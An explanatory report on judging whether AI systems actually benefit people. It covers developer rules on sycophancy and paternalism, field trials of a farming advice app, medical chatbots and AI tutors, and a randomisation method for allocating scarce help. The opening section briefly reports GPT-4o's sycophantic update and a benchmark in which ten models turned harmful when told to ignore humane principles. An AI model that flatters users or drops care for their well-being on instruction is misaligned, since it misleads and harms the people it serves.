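Under the main published rules, assistants should neither flatter users nor override them. In *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (February 2025), OpenAI says its models should "empower users to make their own best decisions", give critical feedback and avoid steering people towards an agenda. *Enterprise Sycophancy* (2026) quotes a rule from that version of the spec that lets the assistant "politely push back" against requests that conflict with the user's best interests. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* treats many rules as defaults that users or developers can override.

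In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic's rules for Claude, main authors Askell and Carlsmith write that Claude should consider a user's long-term flourishing without being paternalistic. It should not encourage reliance on itself unless the person "would endorse on reflection" that kind of reliance. For example, someone who asks for code may not want a programming lesson, but someone who has said they want to improve might. If a person relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can give it while showing that it cares about the person having other support too. If someone chooses something legal but dangerous, Claude may express concern but should respect the decision.

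These rules resemble the distinction between objecting and refusing, but they leave a lot to judgement. Lawfare objects that Anthropic's emphasis on autonomy and individual well-being reflects the values of Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies. A user who thinks a family should decide together whom a daughter marries may not want an assistant to keep asking what she wants for herself, though the daughter might want it to.

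Written rules also don't guarantee behaviour, as GPT-4o's sycophantic update showed, and Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may fall short of its constitution. The instructions a model receives after training matter too. HumaneBench tested 15 models against eight principles of humane behaviour, according to ForkLog. Telling the models to put well-being first raised their scores by an average of 16%, but telling them to ignore humane principles turned ten of them harmful. Businesses that build products on these models write many such instructions, which users may never see.

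Reviewers can check an assistant's replies against its developer's rules, but they cannot tell from a transcript whether a user would, on reflection, endorse relying on the assistant as they do. To find out, a company would have to ask users later, including some who have stopped using the assistant.

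## Testing whether an accurate system benefits people

A company that wants to know whether its chat assistant helps users has to find out how they fare after the chat ends. Evaluators of a model that ranks students for tutoring, or of an app that advises farmers, likewise have to follow the students or farmers. A high accuracy score shows that a system gives correct answers, but people benefit only if several other things also go right.

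### The steps between a score and a benefit

Suppose a charity offers 1,000 farmers an app that answers questions about their crops. The advice has to be good, the app has to work on the farmers' phones, and the farmers have to use it and then farm differently. The change also has to improve the harvest. If 90% of the advice is right, 40% of the farmers use the app, half of those users act on what they read, and acting on good advice raises a harvest by 10%, the average harvest across all 1,000 farmers rises by

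0.9 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 10% = 1.8%

Raising accuracy to 99% would increase this to about 2%, while getting 80% of farmers to use the app would increase it to 3.6%. This calculation doesn't include any crop damage from bad advice, which would make accuracy matter more.

Evaluators call such a list of steps, together with its assumptions, a theory of change. The UK government's *Guidance on the impact evaluation of AI interventions* recommends writing one early and including possible unintended consequences. The *Generative AI Evaluation Playbook* (2026), which the Center for Global Development produced with the Agency Fund and IDinsight, groups the steps into four levels and suggests a minimum test for each.

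| Level | Question | Minimum test |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Model | Does the system perform as intended? | Compare its answers with ideal answers to 30 to 50 typical requests, with expert review, a safety measure and a pass mark |
| 2. Product | Do people use it and keep using it? | Count people who use it once and repeatedly, then try improvements on randomly chosen users |
| 3. User | Do people think, feel or act differently? | Combine a record of behaviour with a short survey, watch for early signs of harm, and check the results against something outside the app |
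| 4. Impact | Do health, learning or income improve? | Compare enough people with and without the product, keep the version fixed or nearly so, and collect data on costs |

A failure early in the sequence usually prevents success later. As *About this playbook* points out, people are unlikely to stay with a tool that performs badly, and their lives are unlikely to improve if they stop using it. But success at one level doesn't guarantee success at the next. For example, students can spend hours on a tutoring app without learning much.

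The result at level 4 also depends on what the comparison group gets. An app may help farmers more than no advice but less than a printed leaflet, so a charity that already hands out leaflets should compare the app with those.

### FarmerChat

Organisations using the playbook wanted to see how others had applied it, so in December 2026 the Center published case studies, which it introduced in *How Five Organizations Evaluate Their AI Tools*. A separate article, the Center for Global Development's *Continuous Improvement Through Evaluation*, applies all four levels to FarmerChat, an advice app from the non-profit Digital Green that serves about 1.6 million farmers in six countries. Digital Green's chief executive co-wrote the article.

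At level 1, further training raised the average share of correct responses the model retrieved on one crop benchmark from 0.26 to above 0.5, though some crops improved much less than others. At level 2, 21% more people completed sign-up after a long registration form was removed, and farmers sent 31% more queries under a deal with a phone company that waived their data charges. Neither change improved the advice. Other signs of use were harder to interpret. Farmers who looked at visual stories had longer sessions, which could mean they were interested or confused.

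At level 3, about seven in ten users in a Kenyan survey said they had taken practical action on their farms because of the app's advice. This is encouraging, but it is self-reported, and the survey had no comparison group to show how many would have made similar changes anyway. Acting on advice also doesn't guarantee a benefit. In the UK trial of personal advice, most participants followed the advice, but weeks later they were no better off than people who had chatted about hobbies.

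Digital Green is now running randomised trials with IFPRI, a food policy research institute, and the University of Bordeaux to test whether the app improves farmers' outcomes. Average results may hide differences between groups. Only 35% of users are women, and interviews suggest that many women distrust an app in a sector that men dominate. Digital Green found that redesigning the app to seem more credible and relevant to women was more effective at attracting them than spending more on recruitment.

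### When the surroundings fail

J-PAL, a research network that runs randomised trials of anti-poverty programmes, wrote the *AI Evidence Playbook* (2026) for governments and donors deciding what to fund. It identifies six ways AI could help, including by targeting programmes better, personalising support and assisting frontline workers. It warns that technical scores and records of use cannot show whether a programme improves learning, health or income. J-PAL advises funders to consider how a programme is supposed to work, whether staff can realistically run it, and how it could grow.

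Earlier technologies show why it matters to test a system where people will use it. In *How AI can put 20 years of development evidence to work*, J-PAL's director, Iqbal Dhaliwal, recalls that One Laptop per Child failed because schools lacked technical support, suitable lesson plans or even electricity. Testing the laptops in a laboratory would not have revealed these problems.

IDinsight's *Bringing implementation science to AI* gives the example of a model that helps rural midwives identify high-risk pregnancies. Even if the model is accurate and midwives refer more women to hospital because of it, patients may still die if the hospital has no blood for transfusions. The playbooks therefore recommend checking whether each part of a programme is working as planned, as well as measuring the final result. If survival doesn't improve, these checks can show whether to fix the model, the referrals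 or the hospital.

### Medical advice from chatbots

People can also fail to use a correct model well. Bean and colleagues (2026) tested this in a randomised trial with 1,298 members of the public, who worked through medical scenarios from a set of ten. Participants had to name conditions that could explain the symptoms and decide what to do, such as see a doctor or call an ambulance. Some used one of three language models, while a control group used whatever sources they would normally use at home. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

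| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, on average | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Less than 34.5% | Less than 44.2% |
| People using their usual sources | Better than people using the models | About the same as people using the models |

A later revision of *Exploring patient trust in clinical advice from AI-driven LLMs like ChatGPT* (2024) summarises two reasons for the gap: people and models exchanged incomplete information, and people had difficulty using the models' suggestions. For example, someone with a sudden, severe headache and a stiff neck might type only that their head hurts after a late night, and the model might reasonably suggest rest and water. If it lists five possible causes instead, the person still has to work out which one fits. When researchers tested the models alone, someone had already selected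 the relevant symptoms and written them down clearly.

Medical training does not guarantee that people will benefit from a model either. *Exploring patient trust* also describes a trial by Goh and colleagues (2024), in which 50 physicians diagnosed cases with or without a language model. Physicians with the model did not reason significantly better than those using conventional resources, although the model did well by itself.

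The models in Bean and colleagues' trial (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+) date from 2024, and current ones may do better. Several of the newer models in HumanAgencyBench often asked for missing information, which is one reason to expect this. But that test used simulated users, and Bean and colleagues found that tests with simulated patients did not predict the problems that real people had. A convincing test of a newer model would therefore need human participants. Studying people who are actually ill would also help, since they may describe their own symptoms more fully than symptoms they read about in a scenario.

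### Three trials of AI tutors

Three randomised trials of AI tutors from 2026 reached very different results. Google DeepMind's *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone* (June 2026) tested the company's own Gemini tutor in teacher-led lessons. Oreopoulos and Low's *One Click Away* (August 2026) studied Khan Academy, an online practice platform, with an AI tutor in Tennessee middle schools. *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring* (October 2026) studied AI tutoring in courses at a US university.

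| | Sierra Leone | Tennessee | US university |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting | Eight weeks of teacher-led use | 18 middle schools | Courses taught by 30 instructors |
| Use of the tutor | Built into lessons | Students seldom used it | Students had access through their course |
| Outcome | Mathematics scores | Achievement | Final grades |
| Result | 0.26 standard deviations higher | Small gains, similar to those without the AI tutor | 0.37 standard deviations lower among sections of the same course |

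If scores follow a bell curve, a gain of 0.26 standard deviations would move a student from the middle of the class to about the 60th percentile, and a loss of 0.37 would move the student to about the 36th. The gain in Sierra Leone was more than students there typically make in a year, partly because typical progress there is slow. The same gain would represent less time in a country where students learn faster. Stronger students gained the most, so the tutor may have widened the gap between them and their classmates. A planner who gives extra weight to the worst-off would therefore value this result less than one who considers only the average gain.

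The Tennessee trial provides little evidence about how the tutor affects students who use it regularly. Suppose access to a tutor raises the average score by 0.02 standard deviations, but only 10% of students use it. If access makes no difference to the rest, the users gained an average of 0.2 standard deviations (0.02 / 0.1). The 0.2 is useful to a researcher who wants to improve the tutor, but a school deciding whether to buy it should look at the 0.02, because that is the average gain the purchase would produce unless the school could also get more students to use the tutor.

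A final grade measures learning less directly than a mathematics test does, because it can also reflect homework, attendance and how an instructor marks. The university students may have learned less, or they may have learned as much but handed in less work. Comparing sections of the same course removes differences between subjects but doesn't separate these explanations. It would help to give every section an exam, taken without the tutor and marked by graders who don't know which students had access to it. Even a mathematics score may not show whether students remember the material a year later.

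The results suggest that tutors may work when teachers lead the sessions and fail when students use them alone, but the trials also differed in country, age group, product and outcome, which could explain the results instead. To test the teacher's role, researchers could give the same tutor to many classes and randomly choose which teachers build it into their lessons.

### Helping people in need while testing the help

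A randomised trial usually withholds help from some people, and staff may refuse to do that when those people are in serious need. But if staff give every place to the people with the highest need, those who get help differ in need from those who don't, so the two groups can't be compared directly. Researchers can instead compare people just above and just below the cut-off for getting a place. Researchers did this in Wisconsin, but their estimate was too imprecise to rule out no effect.

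Wilder and Welle (2025), in *Learning treatment effects while treating those in need*, propose a compromise. Each person gets a probability of receiving help, p(x), which is higher for people in greater need but never reaches 0 or 1. For a given number of people, the variance of the best estimate of the average effect is proportional to

V = E[v₁(x) / p(x) + v₀(x) / (1 − p(x)) + (τ(x) − τ)²]

Here x is what staff know about a person, and v₁ and v₀ are how much outcomes vary among similar people with and without help, respectively. τ(x) is the effect of help on people like that, and τ is the average effect. If p(x) is close to 1, almost everyone like that person gets help, so there are few people without help to compare them with, and the second term becomes very large. The first term also becomes very large when p(x) is close to 0, because few people like that person get help.

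The policymaker sets a budget and a minimum level of targeting, and the method finds the probabilities that minimize V within those limits. Nobody knows v₁ and v₀ before the trial, so by default the method treats them as equal. In Wilder and Welle's simulations, knowing them exactly would have improved the result very little.

Suppose a county has 50 places in a housing programme and 100 applicants. Half the applicants have a need score of 0.8 and the other half 0.2. The table assumes that outcomes vary equally in both groups and that help has the same effect on everyone.

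| Chance of a place: high need, low need | Total need score of the people helped | People needed, compared with an ordinary trial |
|---|---|---|
| 100%, 0% | 40 | No estimate is possible |
| 90%, 10% | 37 | 2.8 times as many |
| 80%, 20% | 34 | 1.6 times as many |
| 50%, 50% | 25 | The same number |

If 50 high-need applicants each have an 80% chance of a place and 50 low-need applicants each have a 20% chance, about 40 high-need and 10 low-need applicants get places. To estimate the average effect, analysts give more weight to people whose result was unlikely. Each low-need applicant who got a place had a one in five chance, so each counts five times and the ten together represent all 50. The ten high-need applicants who missed out also count five times each. This corrects for the greater initial need of the people who got places.

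Wilder and Welle tested the method on two sets of records from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, one covering 9,213 people who had been eligible for housing assistance and the other 76,052 people released from jail. Their method typically achieved 90% of the best possible targeting with about 1.5 to 3 times as many people as an ordinary trial. Comparing people near a cut-off needed 4 to 10 times as many, and would have measured the effect only for those people. Their method also randomizes mostly near the cut-off, where the case for helping one person before another is weakest.

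Wilder and Welle used real records, but they assumed that help would reduce bad outcomes by 10%, with other patterns of effect as checks. Nobody had used the method to allocate actual places. Detecting such a small effect would also take a lot of data. About 39% of the people released from jail returned within a year, so a 10% reduction would bring the figure down to about 35%. By a rough calculation, an ordinary trial with places for 30% of participants would need about 5,700 people to have an 80% chance of detecting this. Wilder and Welle's method would need roughly 8,500 to 17,000, which is too many for a small charity, though a large county might manage it.

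The method also denies help to some people who would otherwise have received it. In the example, ten high-need applicants lose their places to people with lower scores. This is a serious loss if the programme works, but nobody knows whether it does until someone tests it, and the county may be spending money that could have paid for something better. The case for some randomness is strongest when need scores are unreliable, because a strict ranking then turns people away over small differences that may mean nothing.

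### Why researchers seldom prove a benefit

Application papers at major machine learning conferences often stop at benchmark results. In *Fostering the Ecosystem of AI for Social Impact*, Wilder and Zhou (2025) attribute this partly to how reviewers judge them. Reviewers for the special track on social impact at AAAI, a leading AI conference, give credit for novel approaches and for work that is deployed or close to deployment. Those for a similar track at IJCAI, another large conference, look for contributions to state-of-the-art AI and collaboration with partners. The clearest way to meet all these criteria is to invent a method and get an organisation to use it.

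Publication criteria can lead researchers to neglect what their partners need. A food bank may need help setting up a standard forecasting model, but that would not produce a new method to publish, so a researcher might steer the food bank towards a more complicated problem. Once the food bank starts using the new system, the researcher can report a deployment without showing that more people were fed. The food bank may have nobody who can maintain the system after the students who built it graduate.

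Wilder and Zhou want reviewers to accept a wider range of work. Researchers should get credit for showing how an organisation used an ordinary model and whether better predictions led to better results. They should also get credit for new methods that could plausibly help, even if someone else puts them into practice. Simple baselines would be useful too. If a single fact about each person predicts nearly as well as a complex model, a small organisation can use that fact instead.

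Researchers who do claim that a deployed system helped people would face stricter standards. Wilder and Zhou recommend that they:

- publish their hypotheses and planned analysis before collecting data, so that they cannot search the results for a favourable outcome;
- calculate beforehand whether the trial has enough participants to detect a realistic effect;
- explain how the outcome relates to people's welfare, particularly if they chose it because a platform already records it;
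- decide in advance how they will look for groups that benefit more or less than others.

The third recommendation applies to programmes such as ARMMAN's, which first measured whether women listened to health messages and only later asked about their health. Wilder and Zhou would exempt small pilots from most of these rules, as long as researchers limit their claims to whether the system was practical and what went wrong.

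When an organisation won't allow randomisation, researchers tend to compare results before and after a system starts. Suppose a clinic's patients miss 30%, 28% and 26% of appointments in three successive months. The clinic then starts using a model to decide whom to remind, and patients miss 25% in the fourth month. That is three percentage points better than the earlier average of 28%. But if the earlier trend had continued, they would have missed 24%, so the model may have made things slightly worse. Three months are too few to establish a trend, and a similar clinic without the model would make a better comparison. Wilder and Zhou ask researchers to report at least the earlier trend and any change in the people the organisation serves.

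When a model allocates scarce help, giving one person a place takes it from someone else, so a trial should ideally compare whole clinics or counties that use the model with others that don't. But many partners have only one clinic. In that case, researchers can use newer statistical methods to estimate the benefit from a single population, but these require extra assumptions.

Wilder and Zhou base their argument on conference guidelines and their own experience. They do not count how many papers reviewers rejected for lacking a new method, and they acknowledge that conferences accept other kinds of work. They partly agree that proof of benefit belongs in medical or economics journals, where reviewers know how to judge a trial, and they would send a validated clinical model to a medical journal. But they think machine learning researchers also need to learn from one another's experience in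 different fields, which is harder if each result appears only in a specialist journal.

### Time, cost and changing models

Developers often object that by the time a trial produces a result, nobody uses the model it tested. IDinsight's *Adapting evaluation strategies in the era of generative AI* suggests first checking that the model and product work, then running one trial to measure how much the product helps. As the product changes, the team can compare new versions on randomly chosen users, with quicker measures of success when necessary. The Center for Global Development also recommends recording which version each person used and keeping a group without access for comparison with later versions.

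Analysts can combine quicker measures into what economists call a surrogate index. For a farming app, they could use an earlier trial to work out how well repeated use and changes in planting predicted the harvest, then estimate the effect of a new version without waiting for the next harvest. This works only while those measures predict the harvest in the same way. If the new version increases use by sending constant reminders, farmers may open it more often without growing any more food. A large change to the product is therefore a good reason to run another trial.

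A newer model can make an old accuracy score irrelevant within months. It may not change a student's reluctance to open an AI tutor or a patient's habit of leaving out symptoms, though a model that asks better questions might help the patient report more. A trial that records what happened at each step is therefore more useful after an upgrade than one that reports only the final result.

Cost is a stronger objection for small projects. J-PAL offers up to $200,000 for a full randomised trial of an AI programme. That would be about 13 cents for each of FarmerChat's 1.6 million users, a small price for finding out whether the advice helps. For a charity with 500 users, it would be $400 each, and the money might do more good spent on the service. The charity could instead rely on trials of similar products elsewhere and check that its own users behave in much the same way. J-PAL's *An AI evaluation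 framework for the development sector* likewise advises funders to match their demands to a product's stage of development.

For now, small organisations have few such trials to rely on. J-PAL says completed studies of AI programmes are still scarce, although it reports in *What we heard—and learned—at the India AI Impact Summit* that a dozen projects it supports are under way.

### Measuring empowerment in a trial

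Trials usually measure outcomes such as income, illness and test scores, so a system could do well in a trial while leaving people with less control over their lives. The Center for Global Development's four levels partly address this, because its advice on impact mentions gains in capability as well as welfare, and its advice on users includes their attitudes and decisions. But a team could complete all four levels without finding out whether people chose the goal, could challenge the system or could manage without it.

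Researchers can measure much of this. In a study of an AI tutor, they could take the tutor away for a week and see whether students can still solve the problems. In a trial of a farming app, they could ask who in the household decides what to plant and how to spend any extra money. If a woman's harvest grows but her husband takes the income, the trial would show an economic gain but no increase in her power to make choices. IFPRI already has an index of women's empowerment in agriculture, which would suit trials like those it is running with FarmerChat.

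Having a say over the system itself is harder to test on individuals, because a decision about the app affects everyone who uses it. Researchers could instead give the same app to many villages and randomly choose half of them to have a panel that can change the app's advice or withdraw the app. They could then compare harvests and check whether the panels used their power. If harvests were the same, people who value a say only for its results might scrap the panels to save money, while others would keep them because they think farmers are entitled to a say in a system that advises them.
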